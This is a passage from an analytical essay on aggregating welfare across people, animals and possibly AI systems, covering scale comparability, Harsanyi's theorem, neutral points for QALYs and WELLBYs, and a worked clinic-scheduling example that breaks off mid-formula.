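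The product in the bottom row avoids comparisons between people by comparing proportions. Doubling Ann's numbers doubles both products, so their order stays the same. Under a product rule, doubling Ben's level exactly makes up for halving Ann's. The rule doesn't work for impacts, because some are negative and two losses would multiply to a positive number.

### Real changes and changes of scale

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) finds that even if levels and differences of welfare are comparable, the permitted rules can't reflect a range of concerns about distribution. For example, they can't give extra priority to people below some fixed level of welfare, because relabelling the welfare scale could give that level any number.

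Morreau and Weymark think this restriction comes partly from a confusion that Sen noticed in 1977. In their example, option x gives two people welfare levels of 40 and 70, and option y gives both of them 50. Society prefers x for its higher total. Then everyone's welfare really falls by half, to 20 and 35 under x and to 25 each under y. Society now prefers y, because society gives priority to the worst off whenever someone is below a threshold of, say, 30. If someone then measures welfare in units half as large, the numbers go back to 40 and 70 under x and 50 each under y. A rule that uses only the numbers has to prefer x again, although both people are still badly off.

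Their solution is to give the rule the scale as well as the numbers. The threshold then becomes 60 in the smaller unit, and society still prefers y. Nebel goes further and states rules in terms of welfare itself. One of his examples gives priority to the worse off by ranking outcomes according to

Σ −exp(−wᵢ/λ)

where λ is an amount of welfare and not a pure number. Halving the unit doubles both wᵢ and λ, so the ratio stays the same.

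The same approach works on an ordinal scale. A rule can count the people above a particular level and break ties by the position of the worst off. Nebel compares this to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain grade on the Mohs scale. Such a preference doesn't require equal steps between grades. A developer could likewise count how many people an action leaves "able to work", provided that this description defines the level and the number assigned to it can change.

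Nebel even has a rule that adds impacts without comparing people at all. It divides each person's impact by a reference step κᵢ on that person's own scale:

Σ impactᵢ/κᵢ

If Ann's reference step is 1 point and we double her numbers, the step becomes 2 points and her contribution is still −2, so the sum is meaningful. But if we chose a reference step half as large for Ann, her contribution would be −4 and the total −1. Nebel shows convincingly that the mathematics of scales doesn't force us to accept dictatorship or pure summation. However, we still have to justify our choice of reference steps, and Nebel grants that, other things being equal, it is preferable for a theory not to single out special levels or steps.

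### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi tried to derive a sum from choices under risk. In 1955 he assumed that each person's good satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that average utility ranks the gambles that person might face. He assumed the same for the overall good. He also assumed that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

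overall value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

One gamble gives Ann and Ben an even chance of utilities (10, 0) or (0, 10). A second gives them an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0). Each person's average utility is 5 in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, they must then be equally good overall. Overall value therefore can't include a bonus for equal outcomes, because only the second gamble guarantees them. With no bonus that depends on how people's utilities compare, each person's utility contributes separately to overall value. Anyone who prefers the second gamble because it keeps Ann and Ben equal has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

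The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double Ann's utilities, her weight halves and her contribution stays the same. According to *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, the orthodox view is that Harsanyi needed comparisons between people, either as a hidden premise or as a surprising conclusion. The paper defends Harsanyi's own view that he didn't need them. His view is plausible for the claim that some weighted sum is correct, since the weights can adjust for any change of unit. But a system that has to choose between Ann and Ben still needs to know the weights.

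Sen and Weymark object that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare. Suppose people are cautious, and the utility that represents their choices between gambles is the square root of their welfare. One action leaves Ann at a welfare level of 100 and Ben at 0, and another leaves both at 36. The first has more total welfare, 100 against 72, but less total utility, 10 against 12. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks the second action higher, so in terms of welfare it gives priority to the worse off.

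Greaves replies that gambles may settle what distances in wellbeing mean, which would make utility and welfare the same quantity. Nebel replies instead that utilitarians care about how amounts of welfare combine and needn't insist on numbers that add. If we replace every utility u with exp(u), ranking by the product of the new numbers gives the same order as ranking by the sum of the old ones. This removes a worry about privileging addition, but it doesn't show that choices between gambles reveal how large a gain in welfare is. The objection therefore still applies to the cautious people in the example unless we accept Greaves's view.

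Harsanyi also proposed that we could get the missing comparisons by asking people whether it would be better to be Ann in her circumstances or Ben in his. Philosophers call the answer an extended preference. People may answer differently, and we then have to combine their answers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining them runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend giving up Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rate those two.

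### Ways to fix a common unit

Two popular methods for putting people's scores on a common scale give up that requirement. One gives everybody's scores the same range, usually by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. The other gives everybody's scores the same variance, so that one unit is one standard deviation of each person's own scores. The table shows both methods for four possible actions, and the last two columns show the sums of Ann's and Ben's rescaled scores.

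| Action | Ann | Ben | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Q | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equalising the ranges favours Q, while equalising the variances favours P. Three of the four actions are almost the same for Ann, so her scores vary less than Ben's, and equalising the variances magnifies her gain from P. Both methods depend on which actions are listed. If we add a fifth action that would put Ann at −10, her range doubles and each of her points counts for half as much, even if nobody would choose that action.

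A *shared anchor* instead fixes the unit with a step that we assume is equally large for everyone. Quality-adjusted life years use the step from being dead to full health. In *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, Jakubczyk (2022) argues that this gives more influence to people who care most about quality of life. In his example, Rachel thinks the worst health state is twice as great a loss from full health as death is, which gives that state a value of −1. Ross thinks death is twice as great a loss as the worst state, which gives that state a value of 0.5. Their views mirror each other, yet the average value is −0.25, so the worst state counts as worse than being dead.

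Jakubczyk proposes giving each person's largest possible health gain the same size. For Rachel, the worst state then has a loss of 1 and death a loss of 0.5, and for Ross these are reversed. The average loss across the two people is 0.75 for both the worst state and death, so they come out equally bad.

He applied this to a Polish survey in which 1,252 people valued states from the five-level EQ-5D questionnaire, and 63 percent considered the worst state worse than dead. In his simpler regression models, the value of that state rose from about −0.41 to −0.25. In a Bayesian model that allowed for answers below the survey's floor of −1, it rose from −0.45 to −0.11. Like the switch to the new UK value set, this change would favour life-extending treatments.

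Giving everyone's values the same range prevents one extreme answer from dominating the average. If Tracy gives the worst state a value of 0 and Ted gives it −10, the usual average is −5, and Jakubczyk's method gives −0.83. But the method replaces one comparison between people with another. Ted may lose far more in that state than Tracy would in any state or by dying. Jakubczyk accepts that the choice is normative, and his best argument for equal ranges is that they give everyone a similar say in a public decision. That is a reason of fairness, not evidence that the largest health gain is worth the same amount of welfare to everyone.

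### Differences in how people use a rating scale

People's ratings of their own lives can differ because their lives differ or because they use numbers differently. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* compares rating scales to measuring sticks. Unequal steps between ratings are like a bent stick, and different units for different people are like sticks of different lengths.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured these differences with *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 18 of these questions on a slider from 0 to 100. Nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine described a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, for respondents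 to rate as if it were their own. The main analysis covers the 3,358 respondents who passed the quality checks.

Two numbers described each person's use of the scale well. A *shifter* moves all of the person's ratings up or down, and a *stretcher* spreads them out or squeezes them together around a point near 60:

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common rating − 60) + error

The common rating is the average rating respondents would give the same situation. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and 95 percent of the stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Someone with a stretcher of 0.4 would therefore report a 10-point improvement on the common scale as 4 points, and someone with a stretcher of 1.6 would report it as 16 points.

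When we subtract the baseline to get an impact, the shifter cancels out but the stretcher doesn't. In the opening example, the total changes sign if Ben's stretcher is more than 1.5 times Ann's. If stretchers follow the bell curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, the chance of this happening with two randomly chosen people is roughly one in six. Asking the same people to rate again wouldn't solve the problem, since nearly 90 percent of the variance in stretchers persisted when respondents answered again about seven weeks later.

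Differences in scale use distort averages less in large groups. If people's stretchers are unrelated to how much they gain, the differences average out. Otherwise, the raw average gives more weight to people with large stretchers. Respondents' demographic characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variance in stretchers and 7 percent of the variance in shifters. Adjusting for scale use barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The adjustment mattered most for inequality, as the variance in wellbeing fell by more than half after the researchers removed response errors and differences in scale use.

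Calibration has an advantage over equalising variances because it doesn't use the ratings of wellbeing to set the unit. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, standardising each person's answers fails to separate differences in how people use a scale from real differences in their lives. If Ann's life has larger ups and downs than Ben's, standardising removes that difference.

The method depends on people stretching their ratings of circles and of their own lives in similar ways. The visual questions alone provide weak evidence for this, since the correlation between people's ratings of the pictures and of their lives was only 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but respondents may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would inflate it. About three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics, so a general correction leaves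 the rest in place. But the adjustment did strengthen the link between people's ratings of their own height and their height in physical units, as a good correction should.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, Caspar Kaiser calls the study a major methodological innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, tested similar questions on 128 people in the UK, too few to estimate how comparable their ratings were. They report that earlier studies that used described situations generally found the biases too small to change the sign of an effect. That is reassuring for comparisons of large groups, but it is little help in judging an action that affects two particular people.

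If a language model estimates everyone's impacts, differences in how people use scales don't affect the scores. But the scores still lack a common unit if a 10-point loss represents more welfare for one person than for another. A developer can test this by asking the model whether Ann's loss is larger than Ben's gain, and then applying the adding-up condition to steps that belong to different people. Consistent answers are evidence that the model's judgments use a common unit, though those judgments could still be wrong about Ann and Ben.

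### Animals and AI systems

A hen can't rate her life or compare her gains with a person's, so researchers who want to include animals estimate a *welfare range*, the distance between the best and worst welfare a being can have at a given time. They rely on indirect evidence, such as a species' nervous system and its behaviour when injured. To express the impact on a being in common units, they multiply its welfare range by the share of that range it gains or loses.

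Suppose an action moves a hen up by 30 percent of her range and moves a person down by 10 percent of his, and set the person's range to 1. If the hen's range is also 1, the total is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. If her range is 0.1, the total is 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07. The action does more good than harm only if the hen's range is more than a third of the person's.

Giving all beings equal ranges assumes that the difference between the best and worst experiences a hen can have is as large as the difference for a person, so it is not a neutral starting point. Making ranges proportional to the number of neurons is an equally substantive assumption. Equal ranges are still an assumption among people, but they are easier to defend there because people have similar bodies and brains.

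Averaging over uncertainty about the range creates a further problem, which resembles another of Jakubczyk's examples. A daughter wants to spend 12 days of a holiday at the seaside and 6 in the mountains, and a son wants the reverse. The daughter wants 50 percent as many days in the mountains as at the seaside, and the son wants 200 percent. If their parents average these percentages, they get 125 percent, which favours the son for no good reason. If they had instead calculated seaside days as a percentage of mountain days, the average would have favoured the daughter.

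Now suppose we think the hen's range is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 of the person's. Measured in human ranges, the total impact is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 or 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07, with an average of +0.065. Measured in hen ranges, the person's range is 1 or 10, so the total is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 or 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, with an average of −0.25. The sign of the average depends on whose range is the unit, even though the beliefs about the hen are the same. Reporting the result for each possible range is therefore better than averaging the ranges first, unless there is a reason to treat one being's range as fixed.

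The possibility of a zero welfare range is especially important for AI systems, because they may have no welfare at all. The Center for AI Safety's wellbeing scores for language models can't show whether a model has welfare or how large its range is. They describe the model's choices between conversations, and a system with a large welfare range, a tiny one or none could make the same choices. Setting the distance between a model's highest and lowest scores equal to a human welfare range would assume that the model has welfare and that its range is as large as a human's.

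A welfare range, which describes how much welfare an animal can gain, is also different from a moral weight, which is an ethical judgment about how much each unit of that welfare should count. If a hen can gain 0.3 times as much welfare as a person, and a unit of her welfare should count half as much as a unit of a person's, a system that combines the two numbers would multiply the hen's impacts by 0.15. Users who saw only that number couldn't tell how much of the discount reflected evidence about hens, and they might apply the ethical discount again. A developer can avoid both problems by storing the two numbers separately.

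### Totals, averages and harm to one group

Even with a common unit, a sum and a mean can favour different actions. An action that gives one being +3 has a higher mean than an action that gives ten beings +2 each, but a lower total, 3 against 20. Changing the unit doesn't affect either comparison. The sum and the mean disagree here because the mean covers only the beings that each action affects. If we average over the same population of 100 for both actions, counting unaffected beings as 0, the means are 0.03 and 0.20, which rank the actions in the same order as the totals.

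Averaging over affected beings can also make extra harm look like an improvement. Suppose one chatbot answer does 10 points of harm to one person, and another does the same harm to that person plus 1 point to each of nine others. The average harm falls from 10 to 1.9, while the total rises from 10 to 19. A system therefore has to use the same list of beings for every action it compares. If an action changes who exists, no such list is available, and totals of welfare levels depend on where the zero lies. Nebel (2023) argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding up levels presupposes much more than numbers that we can compare between people.

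Neither a sum nor a mean depends on who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people roughly at random, and the other harms only one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently, so Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty for harming one group disproportionately.

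If this penalty is a fixed number, we have to rescale it whenever we change the unit, as with β in the surgery case. Suppose the policy that targets one group does 1,000 units of harm, and we add a penalty of 500 to get 1,500. A policy that does 1,200 units of harm at random then looks better. If a programmer multiplies all the harm scores by ten but forgets the penalty, the targeted policy scores 10,500 and the random one 12,000, so the targeted policy looks better. A penalty of 50 percent of the total harm would avoid this error, since percentages of harm don't depend on the unit. For the same reason, a threshold for "disproportionate" is safer as a ratio, such as twice the average harm to everyone else, than as a number of points.

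Concentrating harm on one individual raises a similar concern. Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Heidari and others to adjust the probabilities of harm before adding up the expected harms. Suppose one policy is certain to do 1 unit of harm to a particular person, and another gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1 percent chance of suffering the same harm. The expected harm is 1 unit in both cases. If we treat a 0.1 percent chance as 0.5 percent, because people often overweight small risks, the policy that spreads the risk scores 5 and looks worse. If we treat it as zero, because people often neglect small risks, the same policy scores 0 and looks better. Changing the unit of harm would not affect either ranking. Beckers and colleagues find cases that fit each adjustment, so a system can't derive a single weighting from people's reactions to small risks.

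## Where the zero lies when lives are gained or lost

An impact is the difference between a person's welfare level with the action and their level under the baseline. In the cases so far, everyone has had both. If an action saves a woman's life, she has a level for each extra year, but no baseline level to subtract from it. We instead subtract the *neutral point* N, the level at which being alive is neither better nor worse for someone than not being alive, so an extra year at level w has an impact of w − N. We can't subtract the zero of an interval scale because its position is arbitrary.

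Suppose a health service can give one person an extra year of life at a life satisfaction of 6, or raise two other people by 2 points each for a year. Assume that a one-point step means the same anywhere on the scale and for everyone. The second option is worth 2 × 2 = 4 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point N lies, but the value of the extra year depends on N.

| Neutral point | Extra year at level 6 | Two-point gain for two people | Better option |
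|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | extra year |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | equally good |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | two-point gain |

The choice turns entirely on whether N is below or above 2, and more accurate ratings wouldn't help to make it.

Adding 10 to every level only relabels the scale, because the neutral point N rises by 10 too and the extra year keeps its value. Distances from a known neutral point therefore form a ratio scale. But someone who keeps the same levels and puts N at 5 instead of 2 is making a different claim about people's lives, because they are saying that an extra year at level 4 is bad for the person who lives it.

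The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026) separates incremental WELLBYs, which count changes in ratings, from level-based WELLBYs, which add up the ratings themselves. Adding up raw ratings puts the neutral point at 0, often without anyone deciding that it belongs there. An AI system that records a welfare level of 0 for anyone who has died also puts the neutral point at 0.

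### The dispute over fixing dead at zero

*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) points out that the researchers who developed the time trade-off in 1972 wrote that they had assigned being dead a value of 0 arbitrarily and for convenience. *Setting Dead at Zero* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2018) argues that the QALY model requires this value.

Their argument starts from the measurement of time. Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, restates it with a woman called Alice, who finds two lives equally good:

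- 10 years in full health, then 10 years at 0.7, which gives 10 + 7 = 17 QALYs
- 15 years in full health, then 5 years at 0.4, which gives 15 + 2 = 17 QALYs

If we move the zero of the time scale by adding 2 years to every period, the totals become 20.4 and 19.8 and no longer match. Roudijk and colleagues conclude that time must be measured on a ratio scale. With some further assumptions, they conclude that health values must be too, with dead at 0.

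Schneider replies that the calculation leaves out two periods. The first life also contains zero years at 0.4, and the second contains zero years at 0.7. After the shift, these periods count as 2 years each, and both lives come to 21.2.

Schneider's algebra is right, but both lives in the example last 20 years, so it doesn't show what happens when one life is longer. Suppose Alice finds 17 years in full health, followed by death, as good as the first life. If we add 0.5 to the value of every living state, the first life comes to 15 + 12 = 27 and the shorter one to 17 × 1.5 = 25.5, so the choice of zero no longer cancels out. The totals match again only if we also raise the value of being dead from 0 to 0.5, which adds 1.5 for the three years Alice misses.

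Health economists can therefore assign any number to being dead, as long as they shift the values of all other health states with it. But they can't choose where dead ranks among those states, because that depends on how much life people would give up for better health. Schneider is right that the number is arbitrary, and Roudijk and colleagues are right that the position matters, because it determines how much saving lives counts relative to improving them.

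A textbook objection to giving being dead any value other than 0 is that the dead stay dead forever, so the values would add up to infinity. Schneider answers that the same infinite sum occurs under every option and cancels out when we compare them. This works if we compare the options year by year, since everyone the decision affects is eventually dead under all of them.

Roudijk and colleagues mainly argue, according to their institution, Radboudumc (2018), that a model that multiplies quality by time needs one state whose duration makes no difference, and that being dead is the only such state. A related argument uses the zero-condition, which Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues applied to QALYs in *The Zero-Condition*. Under this condition, all health states are equally good if they last no time. If being dead for ten years is as good as spending zero years in some health state, then dead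 must have a value of 0. Schneider objects that nobody could choose between these two options because they describe the same situation.

A living state exactly as good as being dead would also qualify as the neutral point, because how long it lasted would make no difference to the patient. The argument does show that adding up quality times years lived requires a neutral point, but researchers could look for it among living states.

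### Valuing health without mentioning death

Sampson and colleagues want interviewers to stop asking about death. They argue that an interval scale is enough because health services only compare changes in QALYs. They also argue that dead people produce no QALYs wherever the zero lies, because they have no years of life. Researchers could then give the value 0 to the worst state a questionnaire describes, and no state would have a negative value.

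This proposal can reverse a choice between treatments. Suppose the worst state has a value of −0.5 on the usual scale. One treatment raises a patient from 0.4 to 0.7 for four years, and another gives a patient two more years at 0.4. If we rescale so that the worst state is 0 and full health is still 1, 0.4 becomes 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.8.

| Treatment | Gain with dead at 0 | Gain with the worst state at 0 |
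|---|---|---|
| Better health for four years | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Two more years of life | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

An interval scale isn't enough here, because the two treatments lead to lives of different lengths. If being dead scores zero on the new scale, a year in the worst state counts as equal to being dead, which nobody in the example believes. Being dead should score one third. Subtracting one third from the value of each extra year reduces the second treatment's gain to 0.53, which puts the first treatment ahead again.

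Jakubczyk raises a similar objection to *Drop Dead*. Most health technologies exist to postpone death, so we have to measure their benefit against being dead.

Sampson and colleagues published a later version of their argument as *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024). A passage in Healthcare Economist's *Why are QALYs 0 when you are dead?* (2024) explains negative values as shortfalls from full health. If a year in some state is worse than a year in full health by the value of 1.1 healthy years, the state has a value of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. But to say what a healthy year is worth, we have to compare having the year with not having it, so the value still depends on a comparison with being dead.

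Their practical complaints are more persuasive. In one study they cite, more than 40 percent of respondents hadn't noticed that a 10-year time trade-off implied a shorter life than they could expect. Thirty-six of 66 valuation studies excluded some answers because of how respondents had treated the dead state. People's views on euthanasia also affect their answers, although those views are not about how bad a health state is.

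One alternative that Sampson and colleagues list would reduce these problems and keep the neutral point. Interviewers can give the value 0 to "a state as bad as being dead" and let respondents place other states above or below it. Two small studies that tried this with a direct rating method got values similar to those from the standard questionnaire. More of the answers were usable, because many people refuse to put a value on being dead.

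### Negative values for human lives

A scale with a neutral point above its lowest level implies that extra years lived below that point count as losses. In *The QALY is ableist* (2021), Schneider argues that a health service should never count extra years as losses. He imagines a patient in a health state valued at −0.1 and a new treatment that would give her ten more years in that state at no extra cost. The treatment would yield 10 × (−0.1) = −1 QALY, so the health service would reject it even if she enjoys her life and badly wants the treatment.

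When gains are averaged across patients, one patient's negative value can also cause the others to lose a treatment. Suppose a treatment adds ten years of life and costs an extra £38,000 per patient, and the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY. For two patients with values of 0.2 and 0.4, the average gain is 3 QALYs, at about £12,667 each. If the patient at −0.1 joins the group, the average gain falls to 1.67 QALYs, the cost per QALY rises to £22,800, and all three lose the treatment. If her state were valued at 0 instead, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

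Schneider's main complaint is that the values come from members of the public who imagine a state, while the patient who lives in it may disagree. He doesn't deny that some states are worse than being dead. When researchers in Sweden asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health, even the worst state in the resulting value set had a positive value, 0.34. In value sets based on public preferences, the share of states worse than dead ranges from 2 percent in Zimbabwe to 60 percent in Singapore. Schneider estimates that about 1.5 percent of adults in England were living in a state worse than dead under the old UK values.

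Some economists reply that patients adapt to poor health and so underestimate what they have lost. That could be a reason to doubt how highly they rate their health, but Schneider seems right that it is a poor reason to tell someone who values her life that she would be better off dead.

His remedy is always to count extending a life as at least zero QALYs. This protects the patient, but it makes the total depend on how we divide up the treatment. Suppose one drug keeps a patient alive for a year at −0.5, which the rule counts as 0, and a painkiller then raises that year to 0, a gain of 0.5. The total gain is 0.5. A single drug that gave the patient a year at 0 would have a total gain of 0, although the outcome is the same.

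Raising all negative values to 0 would avoid the inconsistency, but relief from −0.5 to −0.1 would then count as no benefit. Schneider himself notes that negative values can help people in poor health. In the old UK value set, improving someone's health from the worst state to full health for a year gained 1.59 QALYs, while adding a year in full health gained only 1.

His example better supports a rule that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. A health service can offer any life-extending treatment that costs no more than the current one and let the patient accept or refuse it. That rule doesn't help when the patient can't express a view, as with young children, or when the treatment costs more and other patients have a claim on the money.

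### The neutral point on a life-satisfaction scale

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give a formula for the WELLBYs gained by saving a life:

Σ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + G × R

Wₜ is the person's life satisfaction in year t, and δ is a discount rate for uncertainty about the future. G is the grief that each of R other people avoids. Grief affects the life satisfaction of people who are alive either way, so the grief term doesn't depend on N. Ignoring discounting and grief, saving someone who would live 30 more years at a life satisfaction of 7 gains 60 WELLBYs if N is 5 and 150 if N is 2.

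The argument for setting N at 5 is that 5 is the middle of the scale. If wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, a person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has zero wellbeing, and a life with zero wellbeing seems neither good nor bad for her. But many people around the world report levels below 5, and setting N at 5 implies that keeping them alive harms them. Setting N at 0 avoids that implication, but because the scale has no values below 0, even a life of constant agony could not be worse than no life. Setting N at 2 avoids both extremes, though Dupret and Plant consider any choice between 0 and 5 arguably ad hoc.

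The UK Treasury's guidance cites a figure of 2 from an unpublished paper by Peasgood and colleagues, who asked 75 people in the UK to make time trade-offs. In September 2026 Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, collected this estimate and seven others. The first two estimates in the table come from the institute's own pilot survey, by Samuelsson and colleagues.

| What researchers asked | Respondents | Average answer |
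|---|---|---|
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Time trade-offs | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| When life on a ladder from 0 to 10 is "worse than dying" | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| At which level they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Which level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |
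| Comparisons of policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| Comparisons of policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |

The first two answers don't conflict, because the questions are about different things. A woman at level 3 may be dissatisfied with her life and still much prefer it to being dead. Only the first question is about the neutral point. The second is about the point where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction, and we would need a theory of wellbeing to equate that with the point where life stops being good for someone.

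Dupret and Plant suggest how the two points could be consistent. If wellbeing consists in happiness, the neutral point may be 5 on a happiness scale, and people may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy overall when their life satisfaction is about 2. If wellbeing consists in people's own judgement of their lives, each person may be entitled to set her own neutral point, and using an average would then misjudge some people's lives. For someone at level 1 whose neutral point is 0, an extra year is worth +1, but using an average neutral point of 2 would value it at −1.

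The eight estimates come from different questions and average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Leaving out the question about satisfaction lowers the unweighted average to 2.47. Also leaving out the question about an acceptable level, where "acceptable" may mean more than "better than being dead", lowers it to 1.87. In the choice at the start of this section, the extra year is worth 3.18, 3.53 or 4.13 WELLBYs if the zero is at 2.82, 2.47 or 1.87. Only the last of these values exceeds the 4 WELLBYs from the two-point gain.

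The last four rows have a further weakness. Respondents used scales from 0 to 100 that combined several ideas of wellbeing, such as pain, unhappiness and pleasure. The table divides their answers by ten, but 25 on such a scale may not be the same level of welfare as 2.5 on a life-satisfaction scale. The large samples in the last two rows make the averages more precise but don't solve this problem.

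The neutral point can also change the monetary value of improvements for people whose lives are not at risk. *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 for one point of life satisfaction for a year, within a range whose lower end is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY. To convert QALYs into WELLBYs, the Treasury needs to know how many points separate full health from being dead. If people in full health rate their lives at 8, a QALY is worth 6 WELLBYs when N is 2 and 3 when N is 5. For a fixed value per QALY, moving N from 2 to 5 therefore doubles the implied value per WELLBY.

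### Populations of different sizes

Some decisions change how many people ever live. Suppose one policy leads to 10 people who each have a lifetime level of 7, and another leads to 20 people at 5. Which policy has the higher total depends on where we put the zero, but the first has the higher average wherever we put it.

| Zero at | Total for 10 people at 7 | Total for 20 people at 5 | Averages |
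|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 7 and 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 5 and 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 4 and 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 2 and 0 |

Moving the zero up by one point lowers the first total by 10 points and the second by 20, but lowers each average by one point.

Averages still need a scale that everyone shares, including its zero. A common unit is enough only when the group of people is fixed. One policy might lead to a world with only Ann, at 6, and another to a world with only Ben, at 5. Moving Ben's zero without moving Ann's could turn his 5 into 15 and reverse the ranking. We can compare these averages only if we can say whether Ann or Ben is better off.

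Averages need no particular zero, but that is not a good reason to prefer them. Suppose one patient is at 8, and another will be at 3 if treated and will die otherwise. The average among the living is 5.5 with treatment and 8 without, so a system that maximises this average would let the second patient die. We could instead average over both patients in either case, counting the dead one at the neutral point N, but then the comparison depends on N again. If N is 2, the average is 5.5 with treatment and 5 without, which favours treatment. If N is 4, the average without treatment rises to 6, which favours letting the patient die.

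For totals, the philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), uses a neutral level for existence. This is the lifetime level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, if nobody else is affected. With v for that level, the value of a population is

Σ (wᵢ − v)

where the sum covers everyone who ever lives. Like N, v moves with the scale, so relabelling everyone's levels doesn't change which population is better.

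Broome's level concerns whether adding a person improves the world, while the surveys about when life is worse than dying concern whether it is good for an existing person to go on living. Someone could hold that any life above 2 is good for the person who has it, but that adding a person improves the world only if her lifetime level is above 4. Using the survey figure for v would assume that the two levels are the same.

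Broome argues against the common view that adding a person is neutral over a wide range of levels. If neutral means equally good, there can be only one neutral level. Suppose that adding Cara at 5 and adding her at 6 were each exactly as good as not adding her. Then adding her at 5 would be exactly as good as adding her at 6, although she is better off at 6 and nobody is worse off. Broome allows that the neutral level may be vague. If it could be anywhere from 2 to 4, neither population in the table is definitely better, because the larger one is better if the level is 2 and the smaller one is better if it is 4.

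## Checking a decision against other admissible scales: a worked example

Suppose an AI agent manages the appointments at a clinic, and a doctor calls in sick. The agent can leave the remaining appointments as they are, or switch to plan A or plan B. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well off three patients will be over the next month.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
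| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Plan A | 9 | 3 | 8 | +2 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 8 | +1 |

An agent that maximises total impact chooses A. But by adding up impacts, it assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, that a point means the same amount of welfare for every patient, and that Ana's gain can make up for Ben's loss. We can relax these assumptions one at a time and check whether A still ranks first.

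### What the order of the levels settles

Plan B is better than doing nothing whatever numbers we give the levels, because it helps Ben and leaves Ana and Chloe where they were. This stays true even if we relabel each patient's scale separately. Plan A helps Ana and harms Ben under every relabelling. With doing nothing as the baseline, the harm rate is therefore one third for A and zero for B.

If the patients share a scale, we can also apply Kaiser and Vendrik's test at every cut of the scale. An option passes if it puts at least as many people above every level as the other option does, and more above at least one. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) says that such an option *stochastically dominates* the other. An option can pass this test and still harm someone. For example, a plan that left Ana at 5 and Ben at 6 would dominate doing nothing, although it would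 harm Ana.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has more patients above levels 3 and 4, and A has more above levels 6, 7 and 8. A doesn't dominate doing nothing either, because it puts Ben at 3. B does dominate doing nothing, so the order of the levels rules out doing nothing but doesn't decide between A and B.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, make this kind of shortlist of text-generation methods. They combine an automatic score, whose differences they treat as meaningful, with human ratings, which they treat as ordinal. A method stays on the list unless another does at least as well on every scale that fits both kinds of information, and better on some. They compare five methods with human writing and conclude that human writing is still competitive.

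Another way to respect the order is to compare medians, which *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes for happiness surveys. The median patient is at 8 under A and at 6 under B, so A ranks higher. But the worst-off patient is at 3 under A and at 5 under B, so B ranks higher on that comparison, and no shared relabelling can change either ranking. Whether to compare the median patient or the worst-off one is an ethical question. The median also ranks B equal to doing nothing, although B helps Ben and harms no one.

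### The smallest unevenness that changes the choice

Chloe is at 8 under both plans, so A has the higher total if

w(9) + w(3) > w(6) + w(5), or w(9) − w(6) > w(5) − w(3)

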